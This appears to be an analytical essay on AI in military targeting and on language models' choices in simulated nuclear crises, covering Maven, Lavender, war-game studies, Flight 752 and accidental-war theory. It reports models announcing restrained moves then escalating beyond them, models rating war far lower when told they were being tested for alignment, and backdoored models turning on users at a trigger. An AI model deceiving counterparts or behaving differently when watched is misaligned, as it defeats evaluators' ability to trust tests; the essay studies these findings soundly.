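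The claim about what the staff expected needs some caution too. It passed from officials to Bloomberg to a newsletter, and people under investigation have a reason to say they were counting on the software.

### Who or what was to blame?

The people who told Albergotti that humans were at fault have a strong argument based on the type of target. The Minab compound was a fixed site that planners would have chosen in advance, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. On that account, the school was already on the target list by mistake, so Maven did not need to find it. The Washington Post's sources also described a probable intelligence error.

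Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Project Maven in its early years, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also called targeting a dying career field and said that by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. Shanahan has a stake in Maven's reputation, but he criticizes the military that adopted it.

Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The company later added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. This indicates that software could do such checks, but it doesn't prove that the earlier version was defective.

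Critics put more weight on the pace. A former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the bombing was a natural result of the staff cuts and Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. Bryant told The Intercept (2026) that the bombing was a "failure in fundamental targeting doctrine and standards". He said that relying on old imagery was common, but that a targeter should treat the first picture as only a starting point. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that the outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

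The critics argue that a smaller staff could not have prepared so many strikes without Maven, which is plausible given how much labour the software saved in exercises. But a slower campaign might still have hit the school, because the mistake had survived several reviews in peacetime. To spare the school, someone would also have had to compare the record with a new image. Maven made it possible to skip that comparison and still produce a target list on time, and commanders decided to accept the list.

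The public record does not show what the officer who approved the strike saw on the screen. If the date of the last review was prominent, the fault lies mostly with the people who ignored it, but Maven's designers share the blame if it displayed old and recent records the same way. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, and they have received no public answer.

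### The role of Claude

Reports disagree about what Claude, then part of Maven, did in the campaign. The New York Times wrote that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, wrote that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The military struck about that many targets, so the figure may be the number struck in the whole campaign rather than the number Claude suggested.

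No public evidence shows that Claude proposed the school or summarised the record that misidentified it. Investigators examined whether an AI model was to blame, according to the New York Times. In June, The Next Web reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. Amodei said that a human makes the final decision, but a summary from the model could still have influenced that person.

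### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza, which began in October 2023, raised the question of how long people spend checking a machine's suggestions. Israeli forces used a system called the Gospel to recommend buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the system had produced 100 targets a day during an earlier conflict, whereas the military had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza.

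In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described a second system, Lavender, in the Israeli magazine *+972*, drawing on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. They said Lavender scored Gaza's residents on how likely they were to be militants and marked as many as 37,000 as suspects. Officers received approval to rely on its lists after a check of a sample found it about 90% accurate. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to make sure the person was a man.

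The Israeli military disputes this, saying that it does not use AI to identify militants, that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must independently verify every target. The military is describing what its rules require, while the officers described what they and their colleagues did in the first weeks of the war. The military has not published records of review times, which could settle the matter. The accounts are detailed and come from six officers, but that is too few to show how common the shortest reviews were.

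Going by the reported figures, a 20-second check could achieve little. An error rate of 10% among 37,000 names would mean that 3,700 people were wrongly marked. Confirming that each target was a man would catch the women among them but miss nearly all the men, including any police officer or aid worker whose phone use resembled a militant's.

There was time for more careful reviews. Reviewing all 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, or about 12,300 hours at 20 minutes each. Twenty people working 12-hour shifts could finish the longer reviews in just over seven weeks, and the war lasted far longer than that. If the officers' account is right, the short reviews reflected a decision about how fast to strike, as well as a high opinion of the software.

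In Gaza, the alleged danger was commission error, in which officers act on a wrong suggestion. The officers also said that commanders permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, but the Israeli military denied having such a policy. If the officers were right, many civilians would have died even when Lavender had identified the target correctly. The number of civilian deaths is therefore by itself a poor measure of a targeting program's accuracy.

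### Somalia before and after Maven

An attempt to measure Maven's effect on civilians faces the same difficulty. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), published by Airwars in November, reports that civilian harm from US strikes in Somalia increased after Maven arrived. The Intercept published the analysis under the headline *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, the software reached US special forces at Baledogle airbase in December 2017. Its developers had trained its image-recognition models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia.

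The military keeps secret which strikes used Maven, so Shabibi has to compare the campaign before and after the software was introduced. This comparison can show that harm increased, but not that Maven caused the increase, because other things also changed.

The biggest change came nine months earlier, in March 2017, when Trump relaxed the rules for strikes in parts of Somalia. US Africa Command reported 35 strikes in 2017 and 63 in 2019. More strikes can kill more civilians even if each one becomes safer. If the average had fallen from 1 civilian death per strike in 2017 to 0.8 in 2019, the total would still have risen from 35 to about 50. Counting deaths per strike would correct for the number of strikes, but not for looser rules that made each strike more dangerous.

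The recording of deaths may have changed too. Amnesty International published an investigation of American strikes in Somalia in March 2019, and Africa Command first admitted killing civilians there the following month. When more people look for deaths, the recorded number can rise even if the real number does not change.

Analysts would need the military's own records to separate Maven's effect from these others. They could compare strikes with and without the software in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets. The comparison might still mislead if crews used Maven mainly on the harder cases. The results also might not apply outside Somalia, which Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described to Manson as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

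Shabibi's other conclusion, that there is no evidence Maven reduced civilian harm, is easier to defend. Supporters of the software say it makes strikes more precise, and the military has the data to test that claim.

One case in the article shows how correct output can still contribute to a wrongful attack, because detecting a vehicle does not identify the people inside. During the 2019 raid in Syria against Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, a farm labourer named Barakat. Barakat said they were driving home from work at an olive press. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

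## What do language models choose in simulated crises?

Targeting software helps military staff choose what to strike, but a government could also ask a language model whether to strike at all, or how to respond to a threat. Researchers test such advice in war games because real nuclear crises are too rare and dangerous. They assign a model a country to lead, describe a crisis, and offer a list of actions ranging from talks to nuclear war. Then they score how much the model's choices escalate the conflict.

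### The first experiments

Later studies followed the design of *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), in which copies of one model played eight invented countries for 14 simulated days. Each day a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27. Another model summarised the consequences, and the players read the summary before their next move.

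An action at severity level *x* scored 2^*x* − 4 points. That gives −2 for de-escalation, 0 for ordinary business, 4 for posturing, 12 for non-violent escalation, 28 for violence and 60 for a nuclear attack. A country that took one action of each of the first four kinds in a day would score 14. The table gives averages over ten games that began without a conflict.

| Model | Score per country per day | Violent non-nuclear actions per game | Nuclear actions per game |
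|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 20.9 | 11.4 | 1.2 |
| GPT-4 | 9.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 4.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 4.4 | 6.0 | 0.4 |
| GPT-4-Base | 19.1 | 16.3 | 20.4 |

All five models escalated, and in some games the escalation score rose by more than half in a single day. GPT-4-Base, a model without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm, once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its reason for a nuclear attack.

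A high score doesn't necessarily mean that a model was violent. GPT-4 never used violence in these games, but it scored twice as high as Llama-2-Chat, largely because it took about three times as many actions. Low rates can also mislead. Only 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions were nuclear, but that was still more than one per game.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in a wargame. The experts, in 48 teams, advised a US president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. In the second half of the game, an AI-enabled weapon misfired and killed Chinese militia members. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated whole teams facing the same choices. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The number was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

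Without first writing out a discussion between team members, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were less aggressive than the experts. Writing one made them more aggressive, which brought them closer to the experts' level. Even expert teams that began with de-escalation turned aggressive in the second half 65% of the time.

The models were much worse at imitating different kinds of people. Their simulated team members rarely disagreed, and describing everyone on a team as a strict pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels more often when Lamparth and colleagues included the president's priorities in its instructions, even though one of those priorities was to avoid escalation. All the models in these two experiments are now obsolete.

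### Three models in a nuclear crisis

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in simulated crises between two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Newer models have since replaced all three.

The models chose from a ladder of 30 actions. They saw only descriptions, but each rung had a hidden value:

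| Value | Action |
|---|---|
| −95 | Complete surrender |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 100 | All-out conventional war |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are under consideration |
| 450 | Tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
| 725 | Several tactical nuclear strikes |
| 850 | Threaten major cities and demand surrender |
| 950 | Prepare a strategic strike and give a last warning |
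| 1,000 | Nuclear attack on the capital and population centres |

Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intended action and chose an actual one, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at the same time. The side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

| Model | Won, no deadline | Won, deadline | Reached 450 or above | Reached 850 or above | Reached 1,000 |
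|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 36% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 29% | 7% |

The win columns leave out games against a copy of the same model, while the percentages include them.

At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. It then exploited that trust at higher levels, where its actions mostly went further than announced. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time, and it described its unpredictability as "a tool, not just a trait."

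GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most when games had a deadline. Without one, it was restrained, its opponents took advantage, and it lost every game against another model. With a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, the median of the highest escalation rung it reached in each game rose from 175 to 900. In one game, it was behind on the last turn and won with a tactical nuclear strike, after the alternative was described in its reasoning as "certain strategic defeat".

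The deadline may not explain all of this change, because the games with deadlines also used different stories, some of which seemed to encourage a nuclear attack. In one, the side that struck first would probably survive and the other would face annihilation. Another included the statement that "all options must be considered" to prevent the destruction of the regime. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the stories, but considers the deadlines the likelier cause because each model behaved consistently across scenarios.

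No model chose any of the eight concessions on the ladder, even when losing. Payne finds this alarming and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in. The game's rules at least partly explain the result, because a side that conceded while its opponent advanced lost territory, territory decided the winner, and a player got no points for keeping the peace.

### What the 95% counts

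The most quoted result is that 95% of the games involved nuclear weapons in some way, but reports describe their role differently. In King's College London's *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), the headline refers to signalling, the opening sentence to threats of nuclear strikes, and a quotation from Payne to "tactical nuclear use".

The paper uses the 95% figure, or 20 of the 21 games, for two different results. In 20 games, both sides took at least one step at 125 or above, which Payne calls nuclear signalling. At least one side did so in every game. In 20 games, at least one side also acted at 450 or above, which he calls tactical nuclear use.

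That second label is too broad, because it includes the actions at 850 and 950, which are threats. Claude described the threat at 850 as "staying below actual nuclear use." A game with such a threat but no strike would still count as nuclear use. But Payne reports only three occasions when a side made a strategic threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If that count is complete, at least 17 of the 21 games (81%) included a nuclear strike.

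The models used nuclear weapons in most games, but not in most decisions. The two sides together made about 31 choices in an average game. If each choice had a 5% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 80% of games would contain at least one. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, reports, based on Payne's graph, that no model acted at 450 or above in more than 11% of its moves.

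The critique's main objection is to a rule that simulated accidents. Once a player chose 125 or above, the software had a 5 to 15% chance of raising the action by one to three rungs, and it never lowered one. Three games reached all-out nuclear war. In two of them, GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 and 725, and accidents raised those choices to that level. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. The critique is right that the two accidents do not show GPT-5.2 was willing to go that far, although 725 already meant several nuclear strikes.

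Another figure has changed meaning in the retelling. King's College London's *Shall we play a game*, an essay on the study, and Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) both report that opponents de-escalated 25% of the time after a nuclear weapon was used. The paper's 25% covers all nuclear-level actions, including mere announcements. For actions at 450 or above, Payne gives 18% in one place and 14% in another.

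### How wording and settings change the answer

If models escalate because of how people set them up, a different setup may reduce escalation. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated Rivera's game with a small model, Mistral-7B, changing one thing at a time and running ten games for each version. The temperature setting controls how random a model's output is.

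| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1.0) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Add a short summary of research on escalation | Not given | 8% |
| Ask for a plan that balances goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Ask for ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. They showed that simple changes can reduce escalation, at least in one small model. But they did not measure whether the countries still achieved their goals, so some of the restraint may have been bad strategy. Lowering the temperature mainly makes a model stick to its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is restrained. Adding a sentence about winning to the prompt can also presumably make a model escalate more, just as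 a sentence about de-escalation can make it escalate less.

Tests suggest that some newer models will recommend a nuclear strike in a simulated crisis. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) asked nine models to advise a country whose leaders expected to win. The opponent had no nuclear weapons and could not retaliate. Even when the country was already winning comfortably, GPT-5.2 recommended a launch in all 30 English runs, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 40% and Claude Opus 4.6 in none.

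When the prompt was in Japanese, Sonnet's launch rate fell to zero. Part of the effect came from the language in which the model reasoned. With an English prompt, Sonnet launched in 40% of runs when given no instruction about how to reason, 93% when told to write out its analysis in English, and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. An officer could easily add such an instruction without expecting it to affect the advice.

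GPT-5.2 looks far more cautious in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and six other models to recommend one of five options in 76 escalation scenarios, with real countries in the leading role. Every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time. The models recommended either threatening or using them 8% to 23% of the time, and nearly all of these recommendations were threats.

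The advice was also unstable. Jensen and colleagues put every question to each model five times, and all five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions. The same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others on 24% of them. Models chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31% of the time) than when advising the United States (10%), though some of that difference may reflect the countries' actual policies.

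A safety test may not reveal how a model will behave in use. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 20.7. When the models were told at the start of the prompt that they were being tested for alignment with human values, the average fell to 7.3, and every model's rating dropped.

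That sentence also changed which facts mattered most. The chance of success had the largest influence on 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian casualties had the largest influence on 12 when it was included. This happened mainly because the models gave less weight to success and public support. The weight they gave to civilian casualties did not clearly increase overall. An official who approves a model after an obvious safety test may therefore have seen more cautious advice than a military staff will later get from it.

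### Players and advisers

In Rivera's and Payne's games, the models were players. Their choices took effect at once, and no person could refuse them. A player's earlier moves also affect its later ones, because one aggressive choice can draw a response that makes another more likely. An adviser's answer, by contrast, goes to someone who can reject it, ask again or consult a colleague.

Touchent and Jensen come closer to testing advice because they asked models for recommendations, as Lamparth did with simulated teams of advisers. But nobody in these experiments had to decide what to do with a model's recommendation. The effect of advice depends on what people would have done without it and how often they follow it.

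Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of crises, while leaders without the model would make one in 5%. If they follow the model half the time and otherwise decide as before, they will make threats in 12.5% of crises (0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5%). If they follow it one time in ten, the figure is 6.5%. But if leaders without the model would make threats in 30% of crises, following it half the time would lower the figure to 25%.

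None of the war games measured how often people follow such advice. Studies in which people handle a simulated international crisis with a language model's advice appear to be very rare, and Jensen and colleagues list them as future work. The experiments on automation bias are not a substitute, because identifying an aircraft or noticing a red gauge is very different from deciding whether to threaten a nuclear power. Rivera and colleagues warned that people might come to carry out a model's proposals with little thought, which would in practice leave the model in charge, but their experiment did not test this.

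The games are still relevant to advice because an officer can easily recreate their conditions. An officer who asks for options to "win before Friday" sets both a deadline and a goal that rewards aggression.

### Can the models help planners?

Panda and Reddie (2026) argue in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* that games between models show how models behave, not how people would. They are not surprised that the models escalate, because the models learned from writing on nuclear strategy, which covers threats and resolve far more than backing down, and from public statements in which governments exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

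They still see good uses for the models in games with human players. A model can draft scenarios and check them for contradictions, suggest how an opponent might respond, and search hundreds of pages of notes for moments when players' reasons did not match their decisions. Payne goes further and thinks models could play thousands of games to test theories of deterrence, provided researchers first establish where the models' reasoning resembles people's.

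Using models to suggest possibilities is much easier to justify than using them to estimate probabilities. If a model proposes a response that a planning team had overlooked, the team can judge the idea on its merits, regardless of how often the model would propose it. But if a team runs 1,000 games and a threat succeeds in a quarter of them, the team has learned little about a real opponent, especially if the model plays pacifists and sociopaths the same way.

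Even the instability can be useful if planners look for it. A team that asks a model only once may get a nuclear threat that the model would not propose on the next run. Asking the same question five times, changing the wording and asking for ways to back down will give the team a range of options and show how much they depend on the question.

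## How could a wrong recommendation grow into a war?

A wrong recommendation can start a war only if people act on it and another country's leaders respond. Suppose software on a warship misidentifies a fishing boat as a missile boat about to attack, and the captain sinks it. Even if the other country retaliates, the two governments may stop fighting once someone discovers the mistake.

### Six links

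The table divides this process into six links and gives each an invented probability. Each figure assumes that all the earlier links have happened.

| Link | What it requires | Ordinary month | Crisis month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong output | A fault, old data or a trick produces a false threat | 10% | 20% |
| Acceptance | Someone with authority believes it | 10% | 30% |
| Visible action | Forces fire, move or go on alert where the other side notices | 20% | 60% |
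| Hostile reading | The other side takes the action as deliberate | 10% | 50% |
| Response | Its leaders choose force over a protest or a question | 10% | 40% |
| No correction | Nobody exposes the error in time | 10% | 40% |
| All six | | 0.0002% | 0.29% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives the chance of the whole chain, which is 1 in 500,000 in an ordinary month and about 1 in 350 in a crisis. The crisis makes the chain 1,440 times as likely, even though it makes no single link more than five times as likely. A crisis can make all the links more likely at once because crews expect an attack, forces are already moving, each side is watching the other closely, and leaders have less time to ask questions.

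Halving the probability of any one step halves the probability of war, so a safeguard can help at any step. During the nuclear false alarms of the Cold War, people usually stopped the process by not accepting the warning, although American bomber crews had started their engines in June 1980. Errors are harder to correct after the first exchange of fire, because later warnings may be true. If the other country retaliates for the attack on the fishing boat, the ship's software will be correct when it reports an attack.

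### When striking first seems safer

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1960) argued that accidents do not cause wars, because someone still has to decide to fight. He worried that a leader would strike after a false alarm because waiting looked even more dangerous.

A simple calculation shows when that happens. Let *p* be the probability that the enemy is about to attack. Let *C* be the cost of starting a needless war, and *D* the loss that a leader avoids by striking first when an attack is truly coming. Striking is a mistake if no attack is coming, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*)*C*. Waiting is a mistake if an attack is coming, so its expected cost is *pD*. A leader who wants the smaller expected loss strikes only if *pD* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

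*p* > *C* / (*C* + *D*)

If *C* is 100 and *D* is 20, the threshold is 100/120, or 83%. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published 1960) expresses the same rule as odds. Daniel Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) calls the threshold the "critical risk".

| Loss avoided by striking first (*D*), with *C* at 100 | Probability of attack needed to justify striking |
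|---|---|
| 5 | 95% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 100 | 50% |
| 300 | 25% |

A decision aid that overstates *p*, the chance of attack, can put the estimate above the threshold for striking. If the evidence supports a 9% chance but the screen shows 90%, a leader who trusts the screen and follows the rule will strike.

It can also lower the threshold by raising *D*. Suppose the software wrongly reports that the enemy has located most of the country's hidden missile launchers. The leader now expects to lose far more by waiting, so *D* rises from 20 to 100 and the threshold falls to 50%. A leader who puts the chance of attack at 60% would have waited before, but would now strike.

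The most dangerous error may be one that makes a leader believe there is no time to wait. Suppose an attack seems 90% likely, and a second sensor could settle the question in five minutes. If the attack is real, an immediate strike would prevent 20 units of harm, and a five-minute delay would reduce that by 4. If the alarm is false, a strike would cause 100 units of harm. Waiting for the sensor then has an expected loss of 3.6 (90% × 4), compared with 10 (10% × 100) for striking at once, so the leader should wait. But if a countdown on the screen wrongly shows that the missiles will land in two minutes, the only alternative to striking seems to be doing nothing. That has an expected loss of 18 (90% × 20), so striking now looks better.

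An accurate aid can create danger too. Ellsberg gave the example of American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe. Soviet forces could destroy these missiles first, so they would do little to weaken a surprise Soviet attack, but they would make an American first strike more damaging. The Soviet Union would then prefer to strike even when it was less certain that an American attack was coming. Software that reliably finds an opponent's mobile launchers would probably have a similar effect.

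The formula leaves out a good deal, and Ellsberg said his own version could raise useful questions but not provide answers. Leaders cannot measure *C* or *D*, and many would refuse to start a nuclear war at any stated probability. If a country has submarines that can retaliate after an attack, *D* may be small and the threshold close to 100%. Schelling therefore distinguished forces prone to accidents from forces prone to accidental war. Keeping bombers in the air might cause more crashes but would also let leaders wait for better evidence. Similarly, a warning system with frequent false alarms may be safer than one with few if nobody has to act on its alarms quickly.

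### Flight 752

On 8 January 2020, an Iranian air-defence unit shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, a Boeing 737 that had just left Tehran's main international airport. All 176 people aboard died. Two official investigations show how fear of an attack can help turn a technical error into a missile launch, though their findings differ on who was responsible.

*The Downing of Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752* (Government of Canada, 2021) describes how Iran fired some 22 ballistic missiles at two bases in Iraq that housed US troops at about 2 a.m. on 8 January, five days after an American drone killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Iran expected the United States to retaliate, so it put its air defences on their highest alert, but it kept the airport open. The United States did not strike back, but Amir Ali Hajizadeh, the Revolutionary Guard general in charge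 of the missile units, later said that the air-defence network had several times detected incoming cruise missiles and warned every unit.

The unit that fired was a Tor-M1, a Russian-made vehicle with its own radars and missiles. According to the Civil Aviation Organization of Iran's *PS752 Accident Investigation* (2020), its crew failed to realign it with north after moving it, so every direction on the operator's display was wrong by 107 degrees. The airliner was approaching from the southeast, the direction of the airport, at a bearing of 143 degrees. The display showed it at 250 degrees, roughly southwest, where an American missile from Iraq might appear.

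The operator detected the aircraft at 6:13:56. About 25 seconds later he tried to report it to his coordination centre, but the message did not get through. After another 20 seconds he fired, although he was under orders not to fire without permission. He saw that the target was still flying and fired again. In Iran's own timeline, about 45 seconds passed between detection and launch, although Hajizadeh said the operator had ten seconds to decide.

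Iran's investigators described a chain of four events: the misalignment, the lost message, the wrong identification and the unauthorised launch. They concluded that the unit would not have targeted the aircraft if any one of these had been missing.

The Canadian investigators accepted that the operator had probably mistaken the airliner for a threat, but they thought Iran's account blamed him too much. Nine flights had left the airport earlier that night, four of them after the time Iran says the crew moved the vehicle. If the unit was tracking those flights, its superiors should have noticed that it was reporting aircraft in the wrong places. Iran says the unit was on standby until five minutes before Flight 752 took off, but the Canadians doubted this because the air defences were supposed to be on high alert.

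The misalignment should not have changed the aircraft's displayed speed or hidden its climb, so the operator probably had some evidence that it was not a cruise missile, though it is unclear how precisely his equipment showed altitude. The Canadians found no evidence of jamming and thought that, if communications did fail, the alert had probably overloaded the network. If so, the precautions against an American attack helped remove a safeguard against a mistaken launch.

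Canada had lost 55 citizens and was seeking reparations, so its government was not neutral. But Iran denied for three days that a missile was involved, bulldozed the crash site, and left the military's decisions out of its final report.

Escalation stopped after the first three links in the chain to war. The missiles had hit a civilian aircraft from a country outside the dispute, and the United States had no attack on its own forces to answer. The outcome might have been different if they had hit an American military aircraft. The message's failure to get through may even have prevented something worse, because commanders who were expecting a cruise missile did not receive a false report of one.

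### When each side's tools react to the other's

The shooting down of Flight 752 involved only one side's equipment. In a crisis between two countries that both use decision aids, one country's reaction to its aid's advice can trigger a warning from the other country's aid.

Schelling studied this problem with a game in which two players each choose whether to attack. If neither attacks, each gets 1 point. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 0.5 and the victim gets −0.5. If both attack, each gets 0. Each player also has a known chance of attacking by mistake or irrationally.

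If that chance is 20% for both players, choosing peace is worth 0.64 on average and attacking is worth 0.4, so both choose peace. If the chance is 80%, peace is worth 0.04 and attacking is worth 0.1, so both attack. Attacking becomes the better choice when the chance exceeds 50%. Both players attack even if only one player's chance exceeds 50%, because the other then attacks in self-defence and the first, knowing this, attacks too.

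This result is partly reassuring because, below the threshold, fear of the other side's fear doesn't add to the risk of attack. Both players can see that neither has a reason to attack. But the players in this game know the true probabilities and reason correctly. Schelling pointed out that the situation changes if people shoot from nervousness. It would also change if each side had to rely on software that gave wrong assessments of the other.

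Suppose one country's software starts with a 5% chance of attack. Each time the other country raises its readiness, the software treats that move as three times as likely if an attack is coming as if it is not. Over five moves, the estimate rises to 14%, 32%, 59%, 81% and then 93%, passing the 83% threshold on the fifth. But if the other country was only copying the first country's alerts, it would have made the same five moves whether or not it planned to attack, so they were no evidence of a plan. To avoid this mistake, the software would have to account for what its own side had done and how the other side was likely to react.

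Such alerts can also be hard to end because, as Schelling noted, the side that relaxes first may become vulnerable. Both sides may therefore stay on alert, and accidents and false alarms are more likely while they do.

Two countries' tools may also make the same error. If both use the same commercial satellite images or similar language models, one false report could alarm both governments at once, and neither could rely on the other to stay calm. This is plausible, but there is no known case of it.

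An enemy or a third party could also deliberately cause false outputs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn of false sensor data, corrupted training data, and models that behave normally in tests but work against their users when a hidden trigger appears. Kania notes that image-recognition systems are easy to fool and that opponents could exploit this. A government has little reason to persuade a nuclear-armed enemy that an attack has begun, so unintended effects may be the greater danger. For example, a country might blind an enemy's sensors to hide a small raid, and the enemy might fear that it was hiding a large one. An officer who knows such tricks are possible may also reject a genuine message that no attack is under way.

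If software lets one country plan a strike in an hour instead of a day, its opponent has less time to check a warning and more reason to buy faster software of its own. Schelling thought that patience could also spread, because if one side can safely wait, the other has less reason to fear a hasty attack and can wait too.

### Have wars begun by accident?

Many scholars doubt that this chain has ever produced a war. Quackenbush (2023) argues that there have been few, if any, accidental wars. He writes that modern research traces even the First World War, the usual example, to deliberate choices. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) argue that a military mishap might be a pretext for war but not its cause. They cite the historian Geoffrey Blainey, who examined the origins of nearly every war over several centuries. The political scientist Dan Reiter argued in a 1995 article, cited in *Machine Failing*,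 that even pre-emptive wars, in which a country strikes because it expects an attack, almost never happen.

Leaders also often choose restraint after serious violence. According to the Government of Canada, Iran and the United States came to the brink of open hostilities three times between June 2019 and January 2020. Even Iran's subsequent missile attack on the bases in Iraq did not lead to full-scale war at the time. When war did come in February 2026, the United States and Israel chose to start it against Iran.

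Better information can help leaders hold back. In March 1980, tracking showed within minutes that Soviet missiles were not heading for North America. An aid that quickly compared an alert with the weather, known exercises and earlier false alarms could lower *p* and give leaders more time to decide. It is hard to know how often this happens, because a crisis that software helped prevent may leave no record.

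The sceptics have a strong case against the idea that countries slide into wars nobody chose, but their evidence is weaker against the danger that leaders will choose war because of false information. American leaders deliberately invaded Iraq in 2003, but they justified the invasion with intelligence about weapons that did not exist. A historian would not call that war an accident, and probably would not use the word for a war that a president started after seeing a false warning on a screen. Kapitonenko argues that the division between accidental and deliberate wars is misleading because most wars grow out of choices that leaders make under uncertainty. Gartzke, in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that if uncertainty explains why wars happen, chance partly determines which crises become wars.

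Leaders can also deliberately risk a war they do not want. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling described how a government might put pressure on an opponent by letting a crisis become harder to control. If the chance of disaster is one in 20, the government will usually avoid it, but it may still end up in a war it did not intend.

The historical record is also a poor guide to how leaders behave when they have only minutes to decide. Most of the wars historians study began before long-range missiles or computerised warnings existed, and leaders usually had days or weeks to think.

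The record of nuclear peace is too short to show whether deterrence is reliable. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer who studies nuclear risk, calculates that if deterrence had a 1% chance of failing each year, a child born today would be more likely than not to see a nuclear war in a lifetime of about 85 years. The 1% is an assumption, but it is compatible with the record so far. The United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, have both had nuclear weapons for 77 years, and at that rate the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long is 0.99^77, or about 46%.

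The near misses are even fewer. There were six notable missile alarms between 1979 and 1995: four in the United States, the one that Stanislav Petrov reported as false, and the one over the Norwegian rocket. None led to war. But even if each had carried a 39% chance of war, the chance of avoiding war in all six would have been about one in 20 (0.61^6). Schelling made the same point with Russian roulette, where surviving one turn doesn't show that the game is safe.

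This does not mean the risk was anywhere near 39%. The American records show that a launch would still have required several more decisions after those alarms, which is much better evidence of safety than the number of alarms survived. But it is hard to judge the safety of newer tools this way, because armed forces publish very little about how often their decision aids give false warnings or how often officers believe them.

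## Which safeguards have worked?

A false alarm that ends without a war is weak evidence that the people on duty or their equipment prevented one, though both tend to get the credit. If a false alarm has a 90% chance of ending harmlessly without any safeguard, because leaders hesitate or no warheads arrive, then six in a row would all end harmlessly 53% of the time (0.9^6) with a useless safeguard and every time with a perfect one. Six good outcomes therefore favour the perfect safeguard by less than two to one.

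Known near misses are also a biased sample, because people usually learn of a near miss when someone catches the error. Errors that nobody caught and that happened to do no harm mostly leave no trace, so the known cases make people seem better at catching mistakes than they are.

Judging by outcomes can make a fault look like a safeguard. The lost message before the shootdown of Flight 752 may have prevented a wider false alarm, but that is not a reason to use unreliable radios. Better evidence comes from records of how people discovered an error and from experiments that compare people with and without a safeguard.

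### Asking a second source

Checking warnings against independent sensors has the best record. In November 1979 and June 1980, American officers rejected false missile warnings because satellites and radars showed no missiles. Official documents describe what the officers compared and how quickly they noticed the contradiction, so there is evidence for this safeguard beyond the fact that no war followed. Its main drawback is the delay while officers wait for data from a second sensor.

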